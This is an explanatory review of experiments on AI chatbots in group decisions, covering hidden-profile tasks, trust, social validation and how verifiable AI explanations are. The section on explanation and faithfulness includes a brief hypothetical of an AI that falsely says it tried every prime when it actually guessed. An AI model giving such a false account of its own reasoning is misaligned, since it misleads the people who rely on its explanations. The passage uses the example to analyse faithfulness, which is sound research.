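# AI team members with comprehensive and verifiable knowledge: effects on trust and decision accuracy

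## How groups decide, and why they overlook what their members know

An AI team member is an AI system that takes part in a group's discussion and decision by giving information, advice or objections. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such systems practical, and people now use them in meetings and shared workspaces where colleagues make decisions together. Whether the group decides better depends on what the AI knows and on whether the people can tell if it is right. Based on a laboratory experiment with 81 teams, *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing the AI to have comprehensive knowledge, meaning all the facts relevant to the decision, and making that knowledge easy for its human teammates to verify.

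Organisations set up groups partly to combine what different people know, but groups have often been bad at this, since long before AI. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. The commission that investigated the attacks found that several agencies each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricted sharing kept any one agency from putting them together.

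### An AI in a team, and the terms for judging it

When a program advises a single doctor, the doctor compares its suggestion with what they know about the patient and decides. An AI team member advises several people at once, and each of them may know different things. One person may be able to confirm a statement that the others cannot judge, and one person's open doubt can discourage the others from trusting the AI. Zercher and colleagues note that most research on people working with AI has looked at individuals, so it leaves out these effects between team members.

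The word "team" covers arrangements as different as a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a building, and two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and question how far findings from one type apply to another. In a group decision, the AI mostly fills the role they class as advising, which means it offers expert help but has no authority over the people who receive it. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that the word "teammate" need not imply anything humanlike, and they want people to remain responsible for decisions that matter.

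Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that pick the correct option. Complementary performance is a higher standard, which requires people and AI together to do better than either does alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* justifies this standard by pointing out that people can improve simply by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are, in which case (law and ethics aside) it is unclear why they are needed.

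The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines trust, in the standard way, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about whether the AI is competent and honest. Reliance is whether a person accepts, rejects or checks the AI's output, and overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong. Someone can trust an AI and still check everything it produces, or doubt it and follow it anyway because time is short. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

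### The hidden profile

Psychologists study groups' failure to pool knowledge with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. It distinguishes shared information, which every member holds, from unshared information, which only one member holds.

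The most relevant version comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), and Zercher and colleagues later adapted it for teams with an AI. Three people act as an airline's selection committee and choose one of four candidates to pilot long-distance flights. Zercher and colleagues call the candidates Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta. Each has ten attributes, some good (can concentrate for long periods) and some bad (is called a know-all). The designers tested the attributes beforehand to make them about equally important, so counting good and bad points is a fair way to choose.

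Each member reads a sheet with 24 of the 40 facts, six about each candidate. Sixteen of those facts are on everyone's sheet, and the other eight are on that member's sheet alone. Together, the three members have 16 shared facts and 24 unshared ones. The task depends on which facts are shared and which are unshared.

| | On all three sheets | On one member's sheet only | What one member sees | What the three know together |
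|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1 good, 3 bad | 2 good | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Each rival | 4 good | 2 bad | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

To any single member, Gamma looks like the weakest of the four. With all the facts, Gamma is clearly the best, and the three rivals have more against them than for them. Even two members who pooled their sheets completely would see Gamma ahead, with 5 good facts and 3 bad, compared with 4 good and 4 bad for each rival.

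Schulz-Hardt and colleagues checked that the sheets misled people as intended. Sixty-two of the 71 students who read all 40 facts (87%) chose the best candidate, compared with 9 of the 83 who read one member's sheet (11%). When the researchers then gave the task to groups, all 19 groups whose members had the complete information chose correctly, compared with 40 of the 116 groups (35%) that had to piece it together through discussion.

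Each person in those 116 groups could read their own sheet correctly and still favour the wrong option, without being careless or dishonest. If all three members did so, a vote would make their mistake the group's decision. Voting works well when every member's own facts point to the same option as the full set does (a "manifest profile"), because the group can skip the discussion without losing accuracy. Hidden profiles are the case where discussion could improve accuracy enough to justify the time it takes.

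Stasser and Titus had found the same pattern with a different task, in which groups of four chose a student body president from three candidates. When everyone had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate, compared with 18% when part of it was unshared. In one condition, where all four members' sheets favoured the same wrong candidate, discussion raised support for that candidate from 61% of participants to 75%.

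Later experiments mostly agree. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies that used business, personnel, medical and criminal cases, with students and with practitioners, and put the usual success rate of unaided groups between 0% and 30%. The review also noted that researchers had no way of recognising a hidden profile outside the laboratory, so it is harder to say how often real committees face one. In these studies, as Stasser and Titus noted, "best" means only the option that the group's combined information supports, and that information may be incomplete.

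### Three causes of failure

Brodbeck and colleagues combined the explanations in their information asymmetries model. In this model, starting with different facts does no harm if members treat all the facts evenly during discussion. Groups fail because members bargain over their first preferences, keep returning to shared facts, and give more credit to facts a colleague can confirm.

Groups often negotiate over first preferences, with members opening by saying whom they favour and the group then looking for the majority position. In the pilot experiment, one group whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate mentioned no facts and only compared favourites. Groups that agreed on a wrong candidate from the start chose the right one in 2 of 28 cases (7%). They brought up 54% of the available information on average and talked for about 15 minutes, while groups that began with some disagreement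 brought up 71% and talked for about 26 minutes.

Disagreement helped even when every member favoured a wrong candidate. Groups whose members favoured different wrong candidates chose the right one in 12 of 46 cases (26%), and groups in which one dissenter favoured the right candidate did so in 26 of 42 (62%). Stasser and Titus had looked for a benefit from disagreement and found none, but their method was weaker on this point. They tried to create conflict by varying what people read, which shifted preferences only loosely, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed groups according to the preferences people had stated.

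Groups favor shared facts in discussion partly because more members can mention them. Suppose each member of a three-person group has the same probability *p* of mentioning a fact they know, whatever the others do. An unshared fact, known to only one member, then comes up with probability *p*. A fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, since it is missed only if all three leave it out. If *p* is 0.3, the probabilities are 30% for the unshared fact and 66% for the shared one.

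In the pilot task, this is enough to make Gamma look worse than its rivals, even if nobody argues for a favourite. With *p* at 0.3, the group would hear, on average, about 2.5 good and 2.0 bad points about Gamma, and about 2.6 good and 1.8 bad points about each rival. On these simple assumptions, *p* must exceed roughly 0.38 for the points people mention to favour Gamma.

In real discussions, members also repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones once someone has mentioned them, and they prefer to bring up facts that support the candidate they already like. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

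**Social validation** means treating a statement as true because another group member confirms it. A colleague can respond to a shared fact with "yes, I read that too", but nobody can confirm an unshared one, so the others tend to give it less weight. Brodbeck and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated information more favourably if other members could corroborate it, whether or not they had known it before the discussion. People also tend to rate their own information above other people's, a separate bias that further reduces the weight they give to unshared facts from others.

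Social validation explains why some groups choose wrongly even after members have disclosed every fact. It is also unreliable, because two people can confirm each other's mistake. Brodbeck and colleagues allow for an exception that is important for AI. An unshared item can avoid the extra scepticism if it comes with its own evidence, as a courtroom exhibit or a chart in a board meeting does.

The three causes make each other worse. Members mention shared facts early, and unshared facts are more likely to come up later, once the shared ones run out. A group that votes after ten minutes therefore stops before the part of the discussion it most needed. Members are also less likely to raise facts they consider doubtful.

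Groups also face obstacles that the model leaves out. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) report that groups who could earn money by choosing the best candidate still did so less often than they would have by guessing, and attribute this partly to limited memory. Limited memory seems a plausible obstacle in the pilot task too, where participants have to memorise their sheets and hand them in before the discussion starts.

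### Why an AI might help

Some remedies need no technology. Members can withhold their preferences until the group has shared its information, and a chair can ask for information and repeat points that only one person has made. It also helps if members know who is the expert on what, because a speaker's expertise gives them a reason to believe a fact they cannot confirm. But Brodbeck and colleagues observe that measures aimed at only one or two of the biases have mostly failed or produced mixed results, while the successful ones addressed several at once.

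An AI could in principle bring out unshared facts, either by already holding them or by gathering them from members. Zercher and colleagues make the case for an AI that already holds them. An AI with all 40 facts can recommend Gamma, whom few members favour, and an unexpected recommendation gives people a reason to go through the evidence before they count votes. It can also list every unshared fact on request, without forgetting any or, as people often do, holding back those that count against a favourite.

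An AI that starts with no facts of its own could still help a group collect them. Córdova and colleagues match types of help to common group problems: summaries for information overload, prompts to quiet members for unequal participation, and a devil's advocate for premature agreement. Gonzalez and colleagues add that an AI could keep track of who knows what, which is hard for large or scattered teams.

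According to Brodbeck and colleagues, human groups with a directive leader do better than groups with a participative one only when the leader has enough information to favour the best option. When the directive leader favours a worse option, the group does clearly worse than it would have under a participative leader. An AI that knows only some of the relevant facts could have a similar effect. If it had just one of the three pilot sheets, it would recommend Alpha, Beta or Delta and so reinforce the mistake its teammates had already made.

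Social validation adds a second difficulty for such an AI. If it takes the third committee member's place and has only that member's sheet, eight of its facts are new to both teammates, so neither can confirm them from memory, even though all eight are true and count in Gamma's favour or against a rival. When an AI has all 40 facts, at least one person in the room has read each of them and can vouch for it.

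## Comprehensive knowledge: what the team experiments found

The advice to give an AI team member comprehensive, verifiable knowledge rests on one experiment, in which Zercher and colleagues gave the pilot task to teams with and without a chatbot. Teams made much better decisions when the chatbot had every fact, and that result looks sound. The researchers explained it by the knowledge being verifiable, but they did not test that explanation separately. In two newer experiments, the AI had none of the facts and could only help people talk, which gives some idea of how much the AI's knowledge matters.

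### Eighty-one teams and a chatbot called Alex

Zercher and colleagues recruited 223 students and excluded eight because of technical faults in the chatbot, leaving 215 in 81 teams. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their sheets, then wrote down what they remembered and named the candidate they preferred. The researchers told them that one candidate was best and that each member knew things the others did not, and offered a small bonus for a correct choice. Teams had up to 30 minutes to discuss the candidates face to face.

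Twenty-five teams of three worked without AI. Another 28 teams of three could type questions to Alex, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and held all 40 facts. In the remaining 28 teams, Alex held only the 24 facts on one member's sheet. *Team-A collaboration*, an early conference abstract on the experiment by Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, explains that this version of Alex replaced a team member, so these teams had only two people. Participants knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

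The researchers gave Alex instructions, which participants could not see, to weigh each candidate's good points against the bad and treat all attributes as equally important. They adjusted the instructions until Alex gave its facts correctly and named a candidate. Alex recommended Gamma when it had all 40 facts, but one of the three worse candidates when it had one member's sheet.

| | No AI | Alex with all 40 facts | Alex with one member's 24 facts |
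|---|---|---|---|
| People in the team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alex's recommendation | none | right | wrong |
| Alex's facts that no teammate had read | none | 0 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed Alex's advice | none | 19 of 24 (79%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
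| Average trust in Alex (1 to 5) | none | 3.47 | 3.21 |

(The percentages that Zercher and colleagues give for following advice imply totals of 24 and 22 teams, rather than 28.)

The fully informed Alex raised the share of correct decisions by 40 percentage points compared with no AI. The estimate is rough because there were so few teams (the 95% confidence interval is about 15 to 65 points), but luck is an unlikely explanation. This is also the experiment's cleanest comparison, because teams were randomly assigned to work with or without Alex, and both groups had three people reading the same three sheets. The partly informed Alex made no measurable difference to the share of correct decisions.

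Nine of the 28 teams with the fully informed Alex still chose wrongly, although Alex's recommendation was always correct. Even in the experiment's best condition, people and AI together did worse than the AI would have done alone, so they did not achieve complementary performance.

### What changed in the discussions

Without AI, teams rarely chose Gamma, the correct option, unless a member favoured it from the start. The test statistics that Zercher and colleagues report imply that 11 of the 25 teams had such a member. Six of those 11 chose Gamma, compared with one of the other 14. The pattern was similar among teams with the partly informed Alex, where 8 of the 11 teams with an early Gamma supporter chose it and none of the other 17 did. Among teams with the fully informed Alex, early support for Gamma made no significant difference to the decision.

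The profile was less well hidden than in the original pilot experiment, where only 11% of people who read one sheet picked the best candidate. Here, 23% of participants preferred Gamma before the discussion, about the share expected from guessing and slightly more than preferred Alpha. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026), a summary for businesses, is therefore wrong that Alex recommended the option people most strongly rejected. In many teams, one member already preferred Gamma before Alex recommended it.

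When Alex knew all 40 facts, getting the complete list from it seems to have helped. Of the 22 teams that received the list, 18 correctly chose Gamma, compared with 1 of the 6 that did not. But teams decided for themselves whether to ask for the list, and those that asked may have been more careful in other ways too. When Alex knew only some of the facts, teams that received everything it knew did no better. Of those 22 teams, 5 chose correctly, compared with 3 of the 6 that did not receive the full list.

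The list also accounts for much of the rise in the number of facts mentioned. Teams with the fully informed Alex mentioned about 20% of the facts before they consulted it and about 64% afterwards. One reason, seen in videos of the discussions, is that the member at the laptop read Alex's answers aloud. Facts read aloud count as mentioned even if nobody thinks about them, so the jump from 39% to 79% in unshared facts mentioned probably exaggerates how much more the teams considered.

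Teams with the partly informed Alex sent it about 11 prompts each, compared with 8 for teams with the fully informed version, although this difference could be chance. They also asked for its recommendation and expressed doubt about its answers more often. Zercher and colleagues counted 0.90 expressions of doubt per person in these teams, compared with 0.35 in teams with the fully informed Alex.

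Those rates are per person, which exaggerates the difference because two people sharing one laptop each get more turns than three do. Per team, there were about 1.8 expressions of doubt in two-person teams and 1.05 in three-person teams, which is 1.7 times as many rather than 2.6 times.

### From the result to the design advice

Zercher and colleagues get from these findings to their advice in roughly four steps:

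1. Teams decide better with an AI that has all the relevant facts.
2. Teammates can confirm what such an AI tells them, because each fact is already known to at least one of them.
3. People trust an AI more when they can confirm what it tells them.
4. Teams that trust the AI make better use of its knowledge, and so decide more accurately.

The accuracy results directly support the claim about complete knowledge. The other claims are about why complete knowledge helped, and the experiment tests them poorly.

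In principle, teammates could confirm all of the fully informed Alex's facts, because at least one of them had read each fact, but only 67% (16 of 24) of the partly informed Alex's. However, they worked from memory and, on average, could write down only about 10 of the 24 facts on their sheet.

If each person remembers any given fact from their sheet with probability 0.42, independently of the others, at least one person would remember about 23 of the fully informed Alex's 40 facts (57%) and about 11 of the partly informed Alex's 24 (44%). The true figures are probably higher, because people recognise more than they can recall unprompted. If they recognised 80% of what they had read, the shares would be 88% and 64%. Either way, the gap between the two shares is narrower than the sheets suggest, and the fully informed Alex also gave teams many facts that nobody could confirm from memory.

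A larger problem is that Zercher and colleagues never varied verifiability on its own. The two versions of Alex differed in how many facts they had, whether their advice was right, how much of their information teammates could confirm, and how many people they worked with. Any of these differences could explain why teams did better with one version. A cleaner test would give every team an Alex with the same facts and recommendation, but let only some teams keep their sheets during the discussion. If verifiability matters, the teams that kept them should trust Alex more and choose Gamma more often.

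The evidence on trust is weaker still. The two averages differ by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, or a little under half a standard deviation. The statistical test overstates how certain this difference is because it treated the 140 participants as independent, although teammates shared the same discussion with the same chatbot. Participants also answered the questionnaire after their team had decided, so following Alex's advice may have led them to trust it more.

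Some of the questions also come close to measuring how much Alex knew. Participants rated whether Alex "had good knowledge of the candidates" and whether it had considered all their important characteristics. The partly informed Alex lacked 16 of the 40 facts, so a lower score on those questions would be accurate whether or not participants could confirm any of the facts.

Zercher and colleagues found some direct support for their social validation account in the videos. Teams were often more surprised by a new fact from Alex than by one from a colleague, and went over it at length. However, this is an observation from an exploratory study. The researchers had registered their research questions in advance but turned some of them into hypotheses only while revising the paper. The University of Mannheim summary makes a much stronger claim, that trust arose only when people could understand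 and verify what the AI contributed. Yet even the partly informed Alex scored 3.21 for trust, above the midpoint of the scale.

Trust in the AI leads to more accurate decisions only if the AI is right. The fully informed Alex always recommended Gamma, the correct choice, so the 19 teams that followed its advice were the only ones in that condition to choose correctly. The partly informed Alex always recommended a worse candidate, so the nine teams that followed its advice were wrong, and the 13 that rejected it were right to do so. Teams working with the partly informed Alex would probably have done worse if they had trusted it more.

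The teams would have done better to use Alex's facts, including the eight that only it had, and ignore its conclusion, but few did. At most eight of the 13 teams that rejected Alex's recommendation chose Gamma, so at least five rejected one wrong candidate and picked another. They had no particular reason to treat facts and advice differently, because nobody had told them that Alex lacked some of the information. If Alex had begun by saying that it had six facts about each candidate and that its teammates might know others, the results could have been quite different, even with the same partial knowledge.

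The researchers gave Alex a human name and introduced it as part of the team, but participants saw it more as a tool (4.17 out of 5) than as a team member (2.42). Both versions of Alex scored about the same, so this cannot explain why only one of them helped. It does limit how far the findings carry over to other systems, because the experiment is mostly about teams consulting a source and less about how people treat an AI they regard as a colleague.

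The other limit is the model, GPT-3.5, which dates from early 2023. A current model given only one member's sheet might ask its teammates for their facts before recommending anyone. But greater ability alone may not be enough. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a 2025 benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of AI models. Across 15 models, groups often held all the facts they needed and still agreed on a wrong answer, and larger or better-reasoning models were not reliably better at pooling facts.

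### A facilitator that knew none of the facts

If the fully informed Alex helped mainly by getting people to discuss more, an AI without any facts might help as much. Córdova and colleagues tested such an AI with 138 groups of three that used online text chat to choose one of three candidates for a professorship.

Each candidate had ten attributes, such as publications or teaching, rated average, good or exceptional. For each candidate, every member's sheet showed four ratings that everyone had and two that nobody else could see. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most ratings of "exceptional". Candidate A had four, and the other two had three each. A different candidate looked best on each sheet, so one person in every group started with reason to prefer A. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A.

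A third of the groups had no help. Another third had a facilitator built on GPT-5 that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest, each member had a private facilitator whose messages only they could see. The facilitator could send three kinds of message:

- A summary listed, for each candidate, which ratings had come up so far and how many were exceptional, good or average.
- A nudge invited a member who had gone quiet, or who had spoken only in general terms, to contribute specific information.
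- A devil's-advocate message named the candidate the group was settling on and made the case for a rival.

The system checked the chat every ten seconds. If somebody had posted since the last check, one instance of GPT-5 read the conversation and scored each kind of message from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. Its instructions were, for example, to raise the score for a nudge if a member had not spoken in the last eight to ten lines, and for a devil's-advocate message if everyone was agreeing quickly without objections. Scores fell if the group had just received a message of the same kind or had only begun to talk. If the highest score was above 70, a second instance wrote a message of that kind in fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted while it was writing, the system discarded the draft and started again.

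Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With a facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the figure was the same for the private and group versions. Participants preferred the group version, and some of those with a private facilitator complained that it sent members different messages. Nearly everyone saw at least one summary, and most saw a devil's-advocate message, but no condition used only one kind of message, so the experiment cannot show which kind caused the increase.

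The facilitator had no ratings except those that people typed into the chat, but the group version did know which attributes each member had information about, so it could ask the right person about funding or mentorship. Facilitators in real meetings often don't know who has which information. The summaries also kept a running count of exceptional ratings. Since the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, the group could see from the count which candidate was ahead.

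The facilitators did not bring out many more facts. On average, groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of the six unshared ratings for A, compared with 1.9 for groups with private facilitators and 2.3 for groups with a group facilitator. Only the increase with a group facilitator was statistically significant. Much of the improvement seems to have come from groups agreeing more often. Facilitated groups wrote about 60% more messages endorsing a choice and were far more likely to vote unanimously for somebody. Because success required a unanimous vote, the success rate could rise even if no additional group had a majority for A.

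Córdova and colleagues also checked whether the ratings each member had seen by the end of the discussion put A ahead. In some groups, this was true of at most one member. Of these groups, 6 of 28 (21%) voted unanimously for A without facilitation, 15 of 33 (45%) with private facilitators, and 10 of 23 (43%) with a group facilitator. In each group that voted unanimously for A, at least two people did so without having seen ratings that put A ahead. They may have trusted a colleague who had seen more, which is reasonable. But this worked partly because the task guaranteed that one member would start out leaning towards the right answer. If everyone starts out leaning towards the wrong answer, making agreement easier could do harm.

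### More facts, same decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose one of three invented cities to host an international sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, some good, some bad and some irrelevant. Counting good facts minus bad ones, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But every member's own sheet put Myloria first, so everyone leaned toward the wrong city.

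Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message at the start asking them to share everything they knew. Others had a human facilitator, who was an ordinary participant without a fact sheet. The rest had a facilitator built on GPT-4o, which also knew none of the facts and wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators were both told to make sure everyone contributed and to keep a tally of pros and cons.

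Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, without writing more messages. In 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of unaided groups. The AI addressed people by name far more often than the human facilitators did. Some participants said it had got quiet members talking, but others felt singled out.

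None of this improved the decisions. A majority chose Eldoron in 31% of unaided groups, 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with the AI. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers chose their sample size to detect changes in how many facts people shared, so they could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. But a large benefit is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for the AI facilitator's effect runs from about 23 points worse to 7 points better.

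Alsobay and colleagues calculated what each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad facts it had mentioned. Eldoron would have won in 60% of unaided groups and 63% of groups with the AI facilitator, so the extra facts hardly changed which city the discussion favoured. The bigger loss came afterwards, when many groups whose discussion favoured Eldoron chose another city. In a statistical model of the choices, a one-point change in Myloria's score had nearly twice the effect of a one-point change in Eldoron's. This pattern is consistent with people continuing to judge new facts in the light of the city they had liked from the start.

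Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator succeeded because of its design: it sent three kinds of message, aimed at known problems, when they were needed. It also ran on a much stronger model. But the tasks differ just as much, and the difference in members' starting preferences may matter more than anything about the AI. In the original pilot experiment, groups without a facilitator did far better when one member already favoured the right candidate than when everyone favoured the same wrong one. Settling the question would require running the newer facilitator on the cities task.

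### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The three experiments measured different things, so their results of 68%, 56.5% and 23% don't show that an AI with all the facts outperforms a good facilitator, or that a good facilitator outperforms a poor one.

| | Zercher and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Discussion | face to face, up to 30 minutes | text chat, at least 5 minutes | text chat, 10 minutes |
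| Fact sheets | memorised | on screen throughout | on screen throughout |
| Starting point | about a fifth of people favour the best option | one member's sheet favours the best option | every sheet favours the same wrong option |
| Success | the team's choice is right | all three members vote for the best option | most members report the best option |
| Without AI | 28% | 32.6% | 31% |
| With AI | 68% or 29% | 56.5% | 23% |

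The success rates without AI are almost identical only by coincidence, because the chance of succeeding by guessing differed between the experiments. A team in the pilot experiment had a 25% chance of guessing correctly, whereas three people voting at random in the professorship experiment would all choose the best professor less than 4% of the time. The unaided professorship groups therefore did far better than chance, while the unaided pilot teams barely beat it. Both professorship figures would probably be higher if a majority vote were enough, rather than a unanimous one.

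The improvements, like the totals, are hard to compare across experiments, because how much an AI can add depends on what goes wrong without it. People who must rely on memory get more from a complete list than people with their sheets in front of them. A gain of 24 points on one task and 40 on another therefore does not mean that facilitation provides 60% of the benefit of full information. Only comparisons within an experiment are reliable, and none of the three experiments included both an informed AI and a facilitator.

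### What comprehensive knowledge adds

There is no direct comparison, but an AI with all the facts can supply those that nobody mentions, including ones its teammates have forgotten. A facilitator cannot do this and has to wait for members to speak. Even with the better of the two facilitators in the professorship task, teams did not mention most of the unshared ratings for the best candidate.

A fully informed AI can also reach a conclusion that does not depend on the members' initial preferences. This is probably the more valuable of the two abilities, since many groups in the cities task had enough facts but kept their first choice. A team's success depended on whether a member already favoured the right candidate, except when Alex was fully informed. The pilot experiment cannot show whether this was due to the list or the recommendation. Of the 22 teams that got the full list, 18 decided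 correctly, which suggests that the list was responsible, but Alex had also done the counting and named Gamma. Comparing an AI that only lists facts with one that only names a candidate would help to separate the two effects.

The benefit also depends on when the AI shares its information. In *It Depends on the Timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023), a chatbot gave online teams information critical to a product development decision, in either the first or the second half of their work. Teams that got it early made better decisions. In *Chatbot Catalysts* (Gurkan and Yan, 2023), teams that received early help also performed better, and they exchanged more varied information. One explanation is that members respond to early facts by adding their own, but have already made up their minds when late ones arrive.

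Comprehensive knowledge is harder to achieve in an organisation than in the pilot task. To hold every relevant fact, an AI needs access to everything its teammates know, including confidential material, and somebody has to make sure that nothing is missing. In the laboratory, the researchers could check that the AI had all 40 facts. An organisation that believes its AI is fully informed may in fact have one like the partly informed Alex, which gave its recommendation without warning that it was missing facts. A facilitator avoids this risk because it makes no recommendation of its own. Córdova and colleagues point out that it can also work where privacy rules or low trust keep people from giving an AI sensitive information.

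The fully informed Alex was also an unusual expert. It told each member 16 things they had not read, but a teammate had already read each of them. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that an AI helps people more when its evidence overlaps less with what they already have, and recommends training AI to supply what they lack. An AI trained that way would give the team facts that no member could confirm from memory.

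## What makes an answer verifiable

Verification is finding out whether an answer or statement is correct, and verifiability is how easily and reliably a given person can do this for a given output. In the pilot experiment, people could confirm one of Alex's facts only by remembering it from their own sheet. Outside the laboratory, people can also look a claim up, redo a calculation or run a test, which can work even if nobody on the team knew the answer beforehand.

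How verifiable an output is therefore depends on the task, what the person knows and how much time they have. Suppose Alex mentions one of Gamma's strengths. A member who read about it can confirm it from memory, or with near certainty if they still had the sheet. A member who never read about it can only take the word of a colleague who did, which is social validation. If Gamma were a real pilot, either member could call a former employer to check, given the time and a phone number.

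Alex's recommendation is harder to check than the facts it provides. To verify that Gamma is the best candidate, a team needs the facts about all four candidates and a rule for weighing them. A team could have confirmed every fact from the partly informed Alex and still picked the wrong pilot by following its recommendation. Zercher and colleagues' call for knowledge that teammates can verify applies mainly to the facts, but a team also needs to check the recommendation.

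### Explanation, transparency and faithfulness

Designers often have an AI explain its answers to make them easier to judge. An explanation is any account of the reasons for an answer, and it is faithful if it shows how the model reached that answer. Transparency is how much people can see of the system's workings. A transparent AI that explains its answers faithfully can still give answers that nobody can check.

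*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Printing all those numbers would be a transparent and perfectly faithful explanation, but if there were thousands of them, nobody could use the printout to check an answer.

An unfaithful explanation can still come with an answer that is easy to check. Suppose an AI states that 8,633 is 89 times 97 and explains that it tried every prime number in turn, when in fact it guessed. The explanation is false, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. Fok and Weld point out that people do something similar when they reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards. The order matters little if the reasons hold up.

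Faithfulness matters little when people can check the answer itself, but a good deal more when they can check only the reasoning. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision, though they accept that faithful explanations help people learn over time what an AI is good at and help developers find faults. Yet one of their own examples of a single decision depends on faithfulness. An AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. A doctor would be right to become suspicious, but only because the highlight is supposed to mark what the model used. If it marks something else, the doctor may reject a sound diagnosis.

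### Why explanations have seldom improved decisions

Fok and Weld consider a person who receives a recommendation from an AI, perhaps with an explanation, and then makes the final decision. They argue that the explanation can help the two achieve complementary performance, meaning better decisions than either would make alone, only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. An explanation that merely persuades people to follow a better AI cannot make their decisions better than the AI's own.

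A person who can verify an AI's recommendations can be more accurate than either of them alone. Suppose the person alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If the person can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, their accuracy will be between 70% and 80%, depending on how often they follow the AI. If they can recognise every correct recommendation, they can accept those and work out the rest themselves. Provided the AI's mistakes don't fall mainly on cases the person also finds hard, they will be right in 80% of cases plus 70% of the other 20%, which makes 94%. If they catch only half of the AI's mistakes and never reject a correct answer, the figure is 87%.

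Even a poor AI is useful if people can tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine one that labels only 10% of images correctly, but whose correct answers people can always recognise. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with its help.

People can sometimes tell good recommendations from bad without verifying them. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there, not because they have checked the setting. Fok and Weld's claim concerns what explanations add to such knowledge, and they support it with a table of 29 decision tasks from 25 papers.

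| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Did people and AI together beat either alone? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also with only a recommendation and a confidence score | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Most of the 21 unsuccessful explanations showed which inputs had influenced the AI most, for instance by highlighting words in a text. Their tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, estimating the price of a flat and spotting fake reviews. The five successful explanations were for trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

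The pattern is perhaps suspiciously regular. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and some of their decisions look close. They class an AI's written reasons as unverifiable in one experiment with multiple-choice questions about long documents, but as verifiable in a fairly similar one where the explanations were interactive. The successes also came from questions with definite answers, while many of the failures came from predictions about people, so the table cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task. The table also covers older systems. Current assistants give their reasons in sentences and answer follow-up questions, which is more like the explanations in the five successes than like highlighted words.

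Highlighting source text can make an AI's answer verifiable, depending on the question. Fok and Weld compare two cases. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is enough to verify the answer. In the second, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers yes and highlights the opening lines, which praise the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, which a person who reads only the highlights would miss.

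Explanations like the second one can mislead people because they are plausible but wrong. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. At best, they will solve the problem from scratch, so the AI will have saved them no time.

### What a drawn path proves

The clearest example in Fok and Weld is a maze. The AI says whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI says yes and draws a route, the person can trace it. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is correct, however the AI found it and however unreliable the AI has been in the past.

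A line that crosses a wall proves much less, because it rules out only that route. There may be another, so "yes" could still be the right answer. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. An AI that answers "no" has no route to draw. Instead, it could shade an area that contains the entrance but not the exit, and the person could check that walls completely enclose it.

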